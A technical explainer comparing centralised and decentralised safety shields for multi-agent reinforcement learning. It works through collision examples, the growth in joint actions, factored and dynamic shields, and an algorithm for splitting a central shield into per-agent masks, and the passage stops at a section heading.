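# Guaranteeing safety in multi-agent systems: decentralised execution versus centralised runtime control

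## What is a deterministic safety guarantee, and where can it be enforced?

A multi-agent system is a group of decision-makers, or agents, that act in a shared environment, such as robots in a warehouse, trains on a rail network, drones on a rescue mission or vehicles in a platoon. The group can do harm even if each agent behaves sensibly on its own. For example, whether a robot can safely enter an aisle depends on what the robot at the other end is about to do. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) describes safety in such groups as an emergent property that concerns the coupling of all the agents.

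There are two broad ways to keep a multi-agent system safe while it runs. A central controller can check every combination of actions before it takes effect, or each agent can apply its own rules, worked out beforehand. Research on both draws mainly on reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error to maximise reward, and on formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems. Safety proofs in different papers can establish quite different things, even when the papers use the same terms.

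### Agents, joint actions and bad prefixes

The usual model is the Markov game, which has a finite set of states $S$, a finite set of actions $A^i$ for each agent $i$, and a transition function $P$. A state is a full description of the situation, such as the position of every robot and the status of every door. At each step all agents choose an action at once, and their combined choices form the joint action $a = (a^1, \dots, a^n)$. The environment then moves from state $s$ to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s,a)(s')$. The number of joint actions grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents with five actions each have $5^{10}$ joint actions, nearly ten million. A policy is an agent's rule for picking its action, possibly at random. An execution is a sequence $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$ in which every step has a probability above zero.

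ElSayed-Aly and colleagues illustrate the model with a blue and an orange agent on a small grid, each able to move left, move right or stay. Suppose orange is immediately to the right of blue. Three of the nine joint actions then cause a collision: blue stays while orange moves left, blue moves right while orange stays, or blue moves right while orange moves left. If both move left, they don't collide, so whether moving left is safe for orange depends on what blue does at the same time.

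"The agents never collide" is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines a safety property as one where every execution that violates it has a beginning, called a bad prefix, that no continuation can repair. If the orange agent steps into the blue agent's cell at step seven, the execution up to and including step seven is a bad prefix, and good behaviour from step eight onwards cannot undo the violation. Safety properties can also refer to history, as in "a valve, once open, stays open for at least three seconds". "The drone eventually reaches its destination" is not a safety property, because a drone that has wandered for an hour may still arrive. It would become one if the drone had to arrive within 30 minutes.

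A program that only watches for bad prefixes will raise the alarm too late. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before anything has visibly gone wrong. They also give a numerical example of a water tank whose level must stay below 100 litres. The inflow can reach two litres a second, the outflow may be zero, and the valve must stay open for three seconds once it opens. Opening it at 94 litres could therefore bring the level to 100, so the filter they compute blocks the opening at any level above 93.

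*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes the general calculation, which starts with the set of unsafe states. It then adds every state from which the environment can move into the set whatever the agent does, and repeats this step until the set stops growing. This takes time linear in the size of the model. The remaining states form the winning region, and each has at least one action that is certain to keep the system in the region. Safety follows by induction, because the system starts inside the region and every permitted action keeps it there.

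### Every execution, most executions, or the average

A deterministic guarantee is a proof that no execution possible under the model violates the safety property. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) defines a joint policy as satisfying the property only if every execution it can generate does. The environment and the agents may still behave randomly, but the proof must cover every outcome with a probability above zero, however unlikely. The guarantee also depends on the model being accurate. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can keep a system out of every state labelled "collision" but cannot ensure that a camera recognises the object ahead.

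Probabilistic guarantees are weaker. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced filters of this kind for settings with uncertainty. In Könighofer and colleagues' version, an action counts as safe if the smallest achievable chance of reaching an unsafe state within $h$ further steps is at most $\varepsilon$. The horizon is limited because anything with a small fixed chance at every step will happen eventually. However, a limit on each action does not limit the risk of the whole run. Könighofer and colleagues construct a chain of four steps in which action A is free of risk and action B leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. The total risk must be at most 0.1, so an agent can take B only once. Yet the filter permits B at every step, because an agent that took B and then only A would stay within the limit from that step on.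 An agent that takes B all four times ends in a bad state with probability $1 - 0.9^4$, about 34%.

At $\varepsilon = 0$, the probabilistic and deterministic guarantees coincide. A bad prefix is finite and each of its steps has a positive probability, so if the chance of a violation is exactly zero, no violating execution exists. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a library in which the user supplies a model, a safety property and a risk threshold. Its sample code uses a threshold of 0.05 over 15 steps. Setting the threshold to zero does not by itself give a deterministic guarantee, because a 15-step horizon does not cover the sixteenth step, and when no action meets the threshold the library's filter falls back on the least unsafe one. A full guarantee also needs an unbounded horizon (or one as long as the mission) and a start inside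 the winning region.

Requiring zero risk can reduce performance. In a demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, a drone delivers a package among buildings while the wind in each cell has a 5% chance of pushing it off course. With risk thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 over 20 steps, the drone learned to fly between the buildings, keeping slightly farther from them than a drone without a filter. With a threshold of zero, it flew all the way around the buildings and earned a lower reward.

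Most of what goes by the name of safe reinforcement learning limits an average instead. In a constrained Markov decision process every step carries a cost $c_t \ge 0$ beside its reward, and the learner maximises expected reward subject to

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d.$$

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses simple arithmetic to show that meeting a budget on average guarantees little about a single run. Suppose the budget is 25 and a policy has a cost of 0 in 90 out of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within budget, but one episode in ten reaches four times the budget. The paper also tests five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks, and finds that the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task it reports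 also exceeded the budget on average, so averaging only partly explains those figures. The exception was constrained policy optimisation on one of the tasks, which had a mean cost of 19 but an average of 139 in the worst tenth of episodes.

Some results combine the two weaker forms. The safety theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound on expected cost that holds with high probability, so an individual run can exceed the budget even when the bound holds. *SB-TRPO* (2025) instead sets the budget to zero, arguing that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable. Since costs cannot be negative, an expected cost of zero means that violations have zero probability. This is a strict condition in theory, but it is difficult to meet. Tetteh and Fleming point out that the common Lagrangian method, which adds a weighted cost to the objective, does not guarantee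 that even the expected cost stays within budget when neural networks are used.

Penalties in the reward are weaker still. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style introduction, explains that an agent given a penalty of −100 for a collision may still collide if it expects more reward elsewhere or estimates the value of its actions badly. In experiments by ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, rewards alone did not produce policies that reliably avoided collisions.

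### Shields

The filters in the water tank and drone examples are shields. A shield removes or replaces actions that could lead to a violation, whatever policy the agent has learned. Its designers compute it beforehand from the safety property and an abstract model of the environment. The model can leave out everything irrelevant to safety, such as the drone's delivery destination.

It comes in two forms. A pre-shield (Alshiekh and colleagues call it preemptive) acts before the agent chooses, and hands it the set of permitted actions. With $W$ for the winning region, and for a deterministic guarantee, that set is

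$$\sigma_{\text{pre}}(s) = \{a : \text{every possible successor of } s \text{ under } a \text{ lies in } W\}.$$

A post-shield (or post-posed shield, the older term) acts after an action has been chosen. It passes the action on if it is in the set of allowed actions and otherwise substitutes one that is. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) constructs the post-posed shield by picking one of the actions that the preemptive shield would allow. Both forms therefore rest on the same calculation and give the same guarantee.

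Pre-shielding and post-shielding differ in how they fit with a learning algorithm. Pre-shielding needs an algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, and several common algorithms have a version that does. The agent then makes the final choice among the safe actions. Post-shielding works with any agent, including a finished policy designed without a shield in mind. However, it can confuse a learning agent, because when the shield replaces an action, the reward results from the substitute rather than the action the agent picked. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the action that took effect. An agent can also submit a ranking of its preferred actions, and the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one.

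ElSayed-Aly and colleagues built a post-shield that acts on the joint actions of a group of agents. If the blue agent chooses to stay and the orange agent chooses to move left into it, the shield replaces orange's move with staying and gives orange a penalty of 1. The shield changes as few agents' actions as possible. A pre-shield is harder to use with a group because the safe joint actions generally can't be split into a separate list of safe actions for each agent.

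### Training and deployment

Alshiekh and colleagues define safe reinforcement learning as learning an optimal policy while satisfying the safety property during both learning and execution. Adalat and colleagues call a guarantee of this scope "end-to-end". It is hard to meet during learning, because the learner explores by trying actions whose consequences it does not yet know. *SB-TRPO* does not address safety during training and assumes that training takes place in a simulator or another controlled setting where violations do no damage. That is reasonable where a good simulator exists, but ElSayed-Aly and colleagues are concerned with robots and cars that may break while they explore.

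Safe training does not by itself produce a safe policy. Because a post-shield replaces unsafe actions, the agent may never experience their consequences. If the learner credits the replacement action's reward to the unsafe action it chose, it may learn to treat unsafe actions as optimal. Punishing the unsafe choice helps, but Alshiekh and colleagues stress that the final policy may still include unsafe actions. In either case, the shield has to stay on after learning ends.

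Adding a shield only at the end is possible too, and gives the same guarantee from that moment. It tends to cost performance. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compares the two schedules on systems such as a cruise control and an oil pump, and the agents that had the shield from the start did better, since the others had learned strategies with which the shield then interfered. (Confusingly, "pre-shield" and "post-shield" there mean a shield during training and one added after it.)

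### Three places for a centre

Researchers use "centralised" and "decentralised" to describe at least three things: where the safety rules are computed, where the policies are trained, and where actions are checked while the system runs. These choices are largely independent.

The second causes most of the confusion, because of a popular scheme called centralised training for decentralised execution. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) sorts methods by the information agents have. Under this scheme, agents may use central information while they learn, but each acts only on what is available to it at execution. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts as central any information used in training that would be missing later, such as the other agents' policies or an estimate of the joint value. In MAPPO,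 a typical algorithm of this kind, a central network called the critic estimates how well the whole group is doing, and the learning process uses that estimate to improve a separate policy for each agent. The critic estimates reward and never forbids an action, and it is not used after training.

Centralised runtime control differs from centralised training in that a central component receives the group's state during operation and approves or changes joint actions at every step. A system can use both. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues placed their central shield over MADDPG, another algorithm with centralised training and decentralised execution. If the agents lost their connection to the shield, they could keep acting on their trained policies, but the safety proof would no longer cover them.

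Execution can also be decentralised when every rule is computed centrally. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes shield decentralisation as splitting a central filter into filters for the individual agents. Adalat and colleagues also compute centrally, before learning starts, and give each agent its own set of permitted actions, called a local mask.

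| System | Computation of safety rules | Learning | Check at runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO without a shield | None | Central critic, separate policies | None |
| MADDPG under the central shield of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues | Central, in advance | Centralised training, separate policies | One component, on the joint action |
| Independent learners under the shields of Adalat and colleagues | Central, in advance | Each agent updates its own policy | Each agent's own mask |

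### Two agents and one forbidden pair

Adalat and colleagues give about the smallest example in which the outcome depends on where safety is checked. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the joint action (1,1) is unsafe. Here 1 can stand for "enter the single-track section" and 0 for "wait". The team gets the highest reward from (1,0), in which agent 1 enters and agent 2 waits.

A central shield checks the agents' pair of choices against the list of three safe pairs. It allows all three, so the best joint action remains available. If both agents choose 1, it only has to change one agent's choice.

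Without the central shield, each agent picks an action from its local mask without knowing the other's pick, so the admitted joint actions form a Cartesian product, or action rectangle. The cautious way to fill the masks is to permit an action only if it is safe whatever the teammate does. Action 1 fails this test for both agents, because the other agent might also choose 1. Each mask shrinks to {0}, and the only joint action left is (0,0), in which both trains wait.

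Both arrangements give a deterministic guarantee, but they differ in permissiveness, which is how much safe behaviour they leave available. One allows three joint actions and the other allows only one, losing the most valuable actions. Relying on a low probability of collision would recover the lost actions but give up the guarantee. If each agent entered independently with probability 0.05 at every step, they would enter together once in 400 steps on average, but the chance of at least one collision over 1,000 steps would be about 92%.

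If agent 2 commits to always choosing 0, agent 1 can safely choose either action. This allows two joint actions, rather than one or three, and makes (1,0) available again without a controller. Contracts between agents are based on commitments of this sort. Separate masks cannot allow more than two joint actions here, because masks that allow both (1,0) and (0,1) must also allow (1,1).

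## How does a central runtime controller keep a group safe, and what does it cost?

A central controller can allow the two trains all three safe joint actions because its shield receives both choices before either takes effect. Designers work out beforehand which combinations of actions are safe in each state, and the computation required rises steeply with the number of agents. The controller also requires communication at every step.

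### Computing the shield

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues start from two finite automata, simple machines that move between a fixed number of states as events occur. One is a coarse model of the environment. The other encodes the safety property and leaves its accepting states once a bad prefix is complete. For the blue and orange agents, which share a corridor of six cells, the environment model records only the distance between them, reducing 36 pairs of positions to 11 distances. For a search-and-rescue team, they suggest a model built from low-resolution satellite images, which would be too crude for planning but can be enough for reasoning about safety violations.

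Together the two automata define a game between the agents and the environment. The agents form a single player that picks their joint action, and their opponent, the environment, controls everything else. The agents win if play never leaves the safe states. Because the environment is an opponent, the proof covers every possible outcome, however unlikely. The game also assumes that something can hold the agents to a common decision, so the finished shield needs a central component while the system runs.

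The solver finds the winning region as it would for a single agent, but with joint actions in place of single ones. Let $W_0$ be the set of all states that do not themselves violate the property. Each round then computes

$$W_{j+1} = \{s \in W_j : \text{some joint action has all its successors in } W_j\}.$$

When a round removes nothing, the remaining states form the winning region $W$.

On a grid where agents can always stay put, there is little to discard beyond the collisions themselves. The rounds matter when agents have momentum. Suppose two robots drive towards each other along a single aisle. Each moves between zero and three cells per step and can change its speed by one at the start of a step. They collide if together they cover more cells than are free between them.

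If both robots are at speed 3, for example, and brake as hard as they can, they cover four cells in the next step, two in the step after, and then stop. The first round discards the speed-3 states with fewer than four free cells, because the robots collide in the next step. With four or five free cells, they survive that step but are then at speed 2 with at most one free cell left. The first round has already discarded those speed-2 states, so the second round discards the speed-3 states that lead to them. With six free cells, the robots can stop just in time. On a slippery floor, where the environment can add one cell to the distance they cover in any step in which they move, they need eight.

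The shield then permits every joint action that is certain to keep the group in $W$. Suppose both robots are at speed 2 with five free cells between them. Each can brake, hold its speed or accelerate, so there are nine joint actions. The shield permits three: both brake, or either one brakes while the other holds. If both hold, they end the step with one free cell between them and can no longer stop in time. As in the single-track problem, each robot may hold its speed only if the other brakes.

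### Why no safe shield can permit more

The resulting shield is the most permissive one possible for the given model. It blocks a joint action only if at least one possible successor lies outside $W$, where the environment can force a violation whatever the agents do later, so no safe shield could permit that action. Every joint action it permits leads back into $W$, where the same argument applies again, so the shield can permit all of them at once. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) states as a known result that the most permissive shield is unique and is the union of all safe shields.

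The guarantee for single actions also holds for whole policies. Heck, Macák and colleagues note in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) that a classical shield never blocks a policy that already satisfies the safety property. Markov decision processes (MDPs) are the single-agent version of Markov games, but the result applies to a group because a central shield treats the group as a single agent. A team that has learned to coordinate safely can therefore keep its policy unchanged.

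A shield can be both safe and maximally permissive only if the guarantee is deterministic. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can be both when the requirement is a limit on the probability of harm. In their example, the system moves to one of two states with equal probability. Both states offer a harmless action and an action that leads to a bad state, and the total probability of reaching a bad state must not exceed 0.5. A policy that takes the dangerous action in only one of the two states meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both is certain to reach a bad state. A shield follows only one path and has no information about what the policy would have done on the other, so it must either block a safe policy or let an unsafe one through. This problem disappears when the limit is zero, because any path that can reach a bad state is then forbidden.

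A shield is maximally permissive only relative to its model. A coarse model may allow for outcomes that could not really happen, and the shield will then block actions that are safe. Maximal permissiveness also concerns only which actions the agents may take, and they still have to learn to act well. Even so, it is the best argument for central control, because any other safe arrangement based on the same model permits the same joint actions or fewer. Adalat and colleagues therefore use a centrally shielded learner, Shielded-Joint-PPO, as the upper reference point for reward in their experiments, although it falls outside the decentralised setting they study.

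### How the number of joint actions grows

If each of $n$ agents has $k$ actions, there are $k^n$ joint actions. The number of states usually grows in the same way, because each state must include information about every agent. The table assumes five actions per agent and a 10 by 10 grid, with states that record only the agents' positions.

| Agents | Joint actions | Joint positions | Pairs of position and action |
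|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | $10^4$ | $2.5 \times 10^5$ |
| 5 | 3,125 | $10^{10}$ | $3.1 \times 10^{13}$ |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | $10^{20}$ | $9.8 \times 10^{26}$ |

The calculation takes time linear in the size of the model, but the model grows exponentially with the number of agents. A program that checked a billion pairs a second would finish one round in a quarter of a millisecond for two agents, almost nine hours for five, and about 31 billion years for ten. Solvers can avoid listing every pair by storing large sets of states in compact form, and good abstractions also help.

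In practice, central synthesis has still been limited to a few agents. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a central shield for more than two agents on their grid maps. Raju, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2019), in *Online Synthesis for Runtime Enforcement of Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe central synthesis as intractable beyond four agents on a five-by-five grid. They also list the sizes of the games a central solver would face, from $10^8$ states for three agents on nine cells to $10^{282}$ for 30 agents on 2,500 cells. These figures are consistent with counting each agent's planned moves as well as its position. Three agents on nine cells have only 729 joint positions, but if each agent also has three planned moves, each in one of four directions, the count rises to $9^3 \times 4^9$, or about 190 million. Leaving out the plans would make the small games much smaller, but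 30 agents on 2,500 cells would still have about $10^{102}$ joint positions.

Brorholt and colleagues timed the computation of a central shield for a platoon of cars, in which each controlled car must stay between 0 and 200 metres behind the car in front. With three cars, two of them controlled, they stopped the computation after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. At that rate it would have taken more than 16 days. They lowered the maximum distance to 50 metres to shrink the problem. The central shield then took 78 minutes to compute, while separate shields for the same property took three seconds.

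More recent work has raised the limit but not removed it. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) reports that traditional synthesis often fails beyond $10^4$ states. Its method divides the state space into loosely connected parts, computes a shield for each and combines the shields, which raises the limit about a hundredfold. The paper concerns agents that observe only part of their environment, so its state counts do not translate directly to robots on a grid. As a rough comparison, two agents on a 10 by 10 grid have $10^4$ joint positions, and a hundredfold increase would allow one more agent.

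The same growth affects any central learner, meaning one that has to choose joint actions, though a central shield does not require a central learner. Brorholt and colleagues trained a single policy to control nine cars, each with three possible accelerations, which gave 19,683 joint actions. Separate shields kept the cars safe, so the experiment tested only learning. The policy did not improve with more training and was only slightly better than acting at random, which had an average cost of 71,871. Policies trained one car at a time reached 26,435. A second case, a chemical plant with ten production units and nine actions for each, had about 3.5 billion joint actions. The central learner's cost there was 292, compared with 172 for units trained one after another.

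### A reply within every step

Synthesis happens once, before the system runs. Afterwards the controller has to receive the group's state and return a decision at every step. Raju and colleagues observe that work on shielding typically assumes a shield that is aware of all the agents and can affect them instantaneously. In a real system, each stage takes time, and the total must fit within the decision period $T$:

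$$t_{\text{sense}} + t_{\text{choose}} + t_{\text{up}} + t_{\text{check}} + t_{\text{down}} + t_{\text{act}} \le T.$$

The terms stand for measuring the state, choosing an action, sending both to the controller, checking the joint action, returning the decision and starting to carry it out. The controller cannot begin the check until the slowest agent's message arrives.

Brorholt and colleagues use a decision period of one second for the cars and half a second for the chemical plant. They ran their experiments in simulation and give no network delays, so the following timings are invented for illustration. Suppose sensing takes 60 milliseconds, choosing an action 40, transmission 150 in each direction, the check 20 and actuation 100. The total, 520 milliseconds, fits within the cars' decision period but exceeds the plant's by 20 milliseconds.

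For a deterministic guarantee, each of these figures has to be an upper limit. A network with an average delay of 150 milliseconds and an occasional delay of 600 does not meet the budget, because the late message belongs to a possible execution. Designers can include late messages among the environment's moves and give each agent a fallback for when no reply arrives. The fallback must itself be safe in every state where the agent might need it. On a grid, staying put can serve. A car travelling at 20 metres per second has no such option, and braking is safe only if the car behind has left enough room. (An outage that lasts is more serious, since all the agents lose their check together.)

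Delay also reduces permissiveness. In the car model, speeds range from −10 to 20 metres per second, so two cars can approach each other at up to 30 metres per second. In 520 milliseconds, the gap between them can shrink by up to 15.6 metres. The shield must therefore account for every gap that could develop from the measured one by the time its decision takes effect, and permit only the joint actions that are safe for all of them.

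The check can be very quick. The shield of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues stores a replacement for each unsafe joint action, so at runtime it only has to look one up. The drawback is the size of the table. A controller could instead search for a replacement during the step, starting with joint actions that change only one agent's choice. With ten agents and five actions each, there are 40 of these, and another 720 that change two agents' choices. In the worst case, the controller would have to search almost all of the 9.8 million joint actions. Message traffic is less of a concern because it grows only in proportion to the number of agents, with each agent sending one message to the controller and receiving one back at every step.

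### One shield for each region

To reduce the computation needed for synthesis, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues developed factored shielding, which divides the space into regions and computes a small shield for each one. Each shield checks whichever agents are in its region at the time. To cross a border, an agent sends a request to leave one shield and a request to join the other. It crosses only if both shields accept. Otherwise, it takes a default safe action, such as staying where it is.

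In the six-cell corridor, one shield covers cells 1 to 3 and the other covers cells 4 to 6. Suppose the blue agent is in cell 3 and wants to stay, while the orange agent wants to move from cell 4 into cell 3. The first shield refuses orange's request to join, so orange stays in cell 4. The second shield must allow for this possibility, so it cannot let another agent into cell 4 merely because orange has requested to leave. Each shield is designed to handle refusals by the other, so both safety proofs still hold when the shields run side by side.

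Regional shields can greatly reduce the number of joint actions to cover. Suppose that no region ever holds more than two agents. Each agent has its five ordinary actions plus "join" and "leave", so a regional shield must cover $7^2 = 49$ joint actions. Five such regions can serve ten agents with 245 joint actions in total, instead of 9.8 million for a single shield. But if all ten agents could enter the same region, its shield would have to cover $7^{10}$, or about 282 million. Brorholt and colleagues criticise the design for bringing no significant gain in scale unless very few agents ever interact.

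The 2021 experiments compared both kinds of shield on four maps with two agents each. The agents used CQ-learning, in which they act independently except where they have detected conflicts. Each region was a block of three by three cells. The table gives the average steps to the targets and the average reward, from ten evaluation episodes in each of ten runs.

| Map | No shield: steps, reward | Central shield: steps, reward | Factored shields: steps, reward |
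|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 8.66, 89.53 | 7.03, 93.85 | 7.31, 93.74 |
| Pentagon | 10.96, 88.96 | 12.08, 88.44 | 13.20, 84.88 |
| MIT | 42.93, 30.38 | 28.38, 73.94 | 29.96, 37.96 |
| SUNY | 13.97, 84.78 | 11.97, 88.44 | 14.02, 83.77 |

Agents with either kind of shield never collided, while agents without a shield collided on every map. The central shield also gave higher rewards than no shield on three of the four maps, partly, according to the paper, because it removes unsafe actions that can destabilise learning. Agents with factored shields took between 0.3 and 2.1 more steps than agents with the central shield, and on the MIT map they also earned 36 fewer points of reward. An ordinary move reduces the reward by one point, so the extra steps account for very little of that difference, and the paper does not explain the rest.

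Factored shields also worked where a central shield was infeasible. Four agents trained with MADDPG moved towards their targets in an open space divided into regions of five by five units. During 20,000 training episodes, the agents without shields had about 207 collisions in the first task and 14,419 in the second. Agents with factored shields had none in either task, though they earned less reward than the unshielded agents in the second.

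This design cannot coordinate moves across region borders. If one agent is about to leave a border cell, a second agent cannot take its place in the same step, even though the combined move is safe, because the first agent's request might still fail. A central shield could approve both moves together. Each region also needs a limit on how many agents it can hold, and the authors drew the regions by hand for each problem. The design still requires communication, since agents send their actions to an external shield and the shields have to coordinate their responses.

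### Shields that merge and split

Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, address the waiting at borders by having shields travel with the agents. Each agent starts with its own shield, which covers the states it can reach in the next $k$ steps. At every step, an algorithm groups agents that are close together and merges their shields into one that can approve joint moves, so there is no border between them. When the agents separate, the shield splits again. The method also recomputes a shield when it expires or when an agent is about to leave the area it covers.

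This approach reduced the delays. On maps with four agents, both factored and dynamic shields prevented all collisions, but the agents with dynamic shields earned more reward and needed fewer steps. Factored shielding failed in navigation tasks set in an unbounded space, where agents have momentum and can brake, because it requires shields for the entire space in advance. With dynamic shields, groups of 4, 8 and 12 agents had no collisions in these tasks. In the cooperative task, agents whose only protection was a safety term in their reward averaged 1.3, 10.0 and 38.2 collisions for the same group sizes.

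Control barrier functions, which restrict how fast a system may approach the edge of its safe set, also prevented all collisions in these tasks. With 12 agents in the cooperative task, the average reward was −138 with barrier functions and −129 with dynamic shields. The spread around both averages was about ten points over ten test runs, so the difference is weak evidence that dynamic shields are less restrictive.

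The limited lookahead weakens the guarantee. Xiao and colleagues define winning as staying safe for $k$ steps. Their proof relies on a new shield taking over when the old one expires, but it does not show that the new shield will always have a safe action. In the aisle example, suppose both robots are at speed 2 with six free cells between them, and the current shield has one step left. If both accelerate to speed 3, they together cover all six cells without colliding, so the shield permits it. The next shield then starts with two robots at speed 3 and no free cells between them, and every joint action leads to a collision. A shield computed without a time limit would have blocked the acceleration.

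Increasing $k$ alone does not solve this, because a shield used until it expires always reaches a step with only one step of lookahead left. Brorholt and colleagues likewise object that a $k$-step lookahead does not guarantee that the system always stays safe. No collisions occurred in the experiments, which shows that the gap did not matter in those runs but does not prove safety for every execution. One remedy is to require each shield to end in a state from which the agents can remain safe indefinitely, for example with all of them at rest.

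A further experiment removed the braking action and replaced the known environment model with a neural network trained on 300,000 samples of experience. The per-step safety rate stayed above 90% as the number of agents rose from four to eight. That was better than the methods without shields, but some steps still ended in collisions. The paper acknowledges that errors in the learned model could impair the guarantee.

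Dynamic shields also require some synthesis while the system is running, and both the synthesis and the messages have to fit within the decision period. When all the agents gather in one place, which is exactly when the risk of collision is highest, their shields merge into a single central shield, and the number of joint actions again grows as $k^n$ (with $k$ now the number of actions per agent). Xiao and colleagues describe their synthesis as real-time, but they did not analyse how its running time grows, which they list as a limitation.

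Some measurements exist for a lighter online method by Raju and colleagues, which searches for a new route for one agent at a time instead of solving the joint game. With three steps of lookahead, resolving a detected conflict took a worst-case total of 0.27 seconds for three agents on a nine-cell grid and 8.2 seconds for 20 agents on 2,500 cells.

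## When can a joint safety rule be split into separate rules for each agent?

Regional and travelling shields reduce the work of a central controller, but agents still have to exchange messages while the system runs. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) presents a method that converts a central shield into a separate shield for each agent before the system starts. The agents then run their shields without communicating.

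Searching for separate shields directly is much harder than working from a central shield, and some versions of the direct search may have no general algorithm. Starting with a central shield also gives a quick way to detect an impossible task. Separate shields that keep a group safe can always be combined into a central one, so if no central shield exists, no separate shields exist either.

### Two conditions for a split

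Suppose a safety rule requires an even number of agents to choose a certain action. With two agents, both must choose it or neither can. An agent that doesn't know its teammate's choice cannot tell which of its options is safe, so the two must communicate or settle on one combination in advance.

Splitting a joint rule can exclude more safe joint actions as the number of agents grows. If ten agents each choose 0 or 1 and the number of 1s must be even, a central shield permits 512 of the 1,024 joint actions. Separate shields can permit only one of those 512, because any agent free to choose between 0 and 1 could make the count odd on its own. For separate shields to guarantee safety, the permitted joint actions must form an action rectangle, so that any combination of individually permitted actions is safe. Melcer and colleagues call a shield with this property Cartesian.

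The other condition is that the shield is unambiguous, meaning that each agent can work out the shield's next state from what it observes, without knowing which permitted actions the others took. For example, a shield for the rule that an open valve must stay open for three seconds has to keep track of when the valve opened. Suppose each of several agents controls one valve and can see the flow through every valve, but not whether another agent's valve is open. If water sometimes fails to flow through an open valve, an agent that sees a dry pipe can't tell whether another agent's valve is open or closed. A central shield can track the valves because it receives every action, but separate shields may lose track of the state they are supposed to be in.

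Both conditions can be written compactly. Let $C(g,\ell)$ be the joint actions that the central shield permits in shield state $g$ when the agents observe $\ell$, which might be their relative position. Let $D_i$ be the local mask of agent $i$, let $g_a$ be the next shield state after joint action $a$, and let $L(g_a)$ be the observations that are possible there. Then

$$D_1 \times \dots \times D_n \subseteq C(g,\ell),$$

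and for any two joint actions $a$ and $b$ in this rectangle,

$$g_a = g_b \quad \text{or} \quad L(g_a) \cap L(g_b) = \emptyset.$$

The second line always holds for shields that need no memory, and for those in which each observation occurs in only one shield state. Both lines assume that every agent can work out the same $\ell$. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) aims to remove this restriction.

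### Growing the masks one action at a time

One split is always available. For every shield state and observation, the designers can prescribe a single safe joint action in advance. This is safe, but it leaves the agents nothing to learn. The algorithm of Melcer and colleagues starts from such a prescription and enlarges it:

1. Pick any joint action that the central shield permits. Each agent's part of it becomes that agent's first mask.
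2. Take an action that is not yet in some agent's mask, and combine it with every combination of actions in the other agents' current masks.
3. Add the action if the central shield permits all of these joint actions and the next shield state remains unambiguous. Otherwise, discard it.
4. Continue until every action of every agent has had its turn.

In the two-train example, only the joint action (1,1) is unsafe. The algorithm can start from (1,0), which gives the masks {1} and {0}. Allowing agent 1 to take action 0 would permit (0,0), which is safe, so the algorithm adds it to the mask. Allowing agent 2 to take action 1 would permit (0,1), which is safe, and (1,1), which is a collision, so the algorithm discards that action. The result is {0,1} × {0}.

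Starting from (0,1) gives {0} × {0,1} instead. From (0,0), the result depends on which agent's action the algorithm tries first. No rectangle contains all three safe joint actions, so one of the trains has to give way. Melcer and colleagues describe this as giving one agent the right of way. The other agent must accommodate any action the first agent's mask allows, but the first can never leave it without a safe action.

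The most valuable joint action, (1,0), survives only if agent 1 gets the right of way, and the algorithm does not consider reward. If it chose its start and the order of agents at random, (1,0) would survive half the time. In a network with ten such sections, each settled independently, the best joint action would survive in all ten only about once in a thousand attempts. (Contracts make it possible to choose between rectangles by reward.)

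The starting joint action can also affect how many joint actions remain. Suppose two agents have actions 0, 1 and 2, and the central shield permits any combination of 0s and 1s, as well as (2,2). Starting from (0,0), the algorithm keeps four joint actions. Starting from (2,2), it keeps only that one, because 2 is unsafe with any other action. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* avoids this by selecting a rectangle with as many joint actions as possible. This would select the four joint actions here, but it wouldn't decide between the two rectangles in the train example, because each contains two joint actions.

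The algorithm can also reject an action solely because it creates ambiguity. In an example in the 2022 paper, two agents can each go up, left or right. The algorithm has already permitted agent 1 to go up or left when it checks whether agent 2 may go left. Both new joint actions are safe, but they could lead to a shield state that looks the same as others the agents might already be in. The algorithm rejects left for agent 2 because the agents could no longer tell which state came next. It then accepts right for agent 2, which doesn't create this ambiguity.

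### Why the guarantee survives the split

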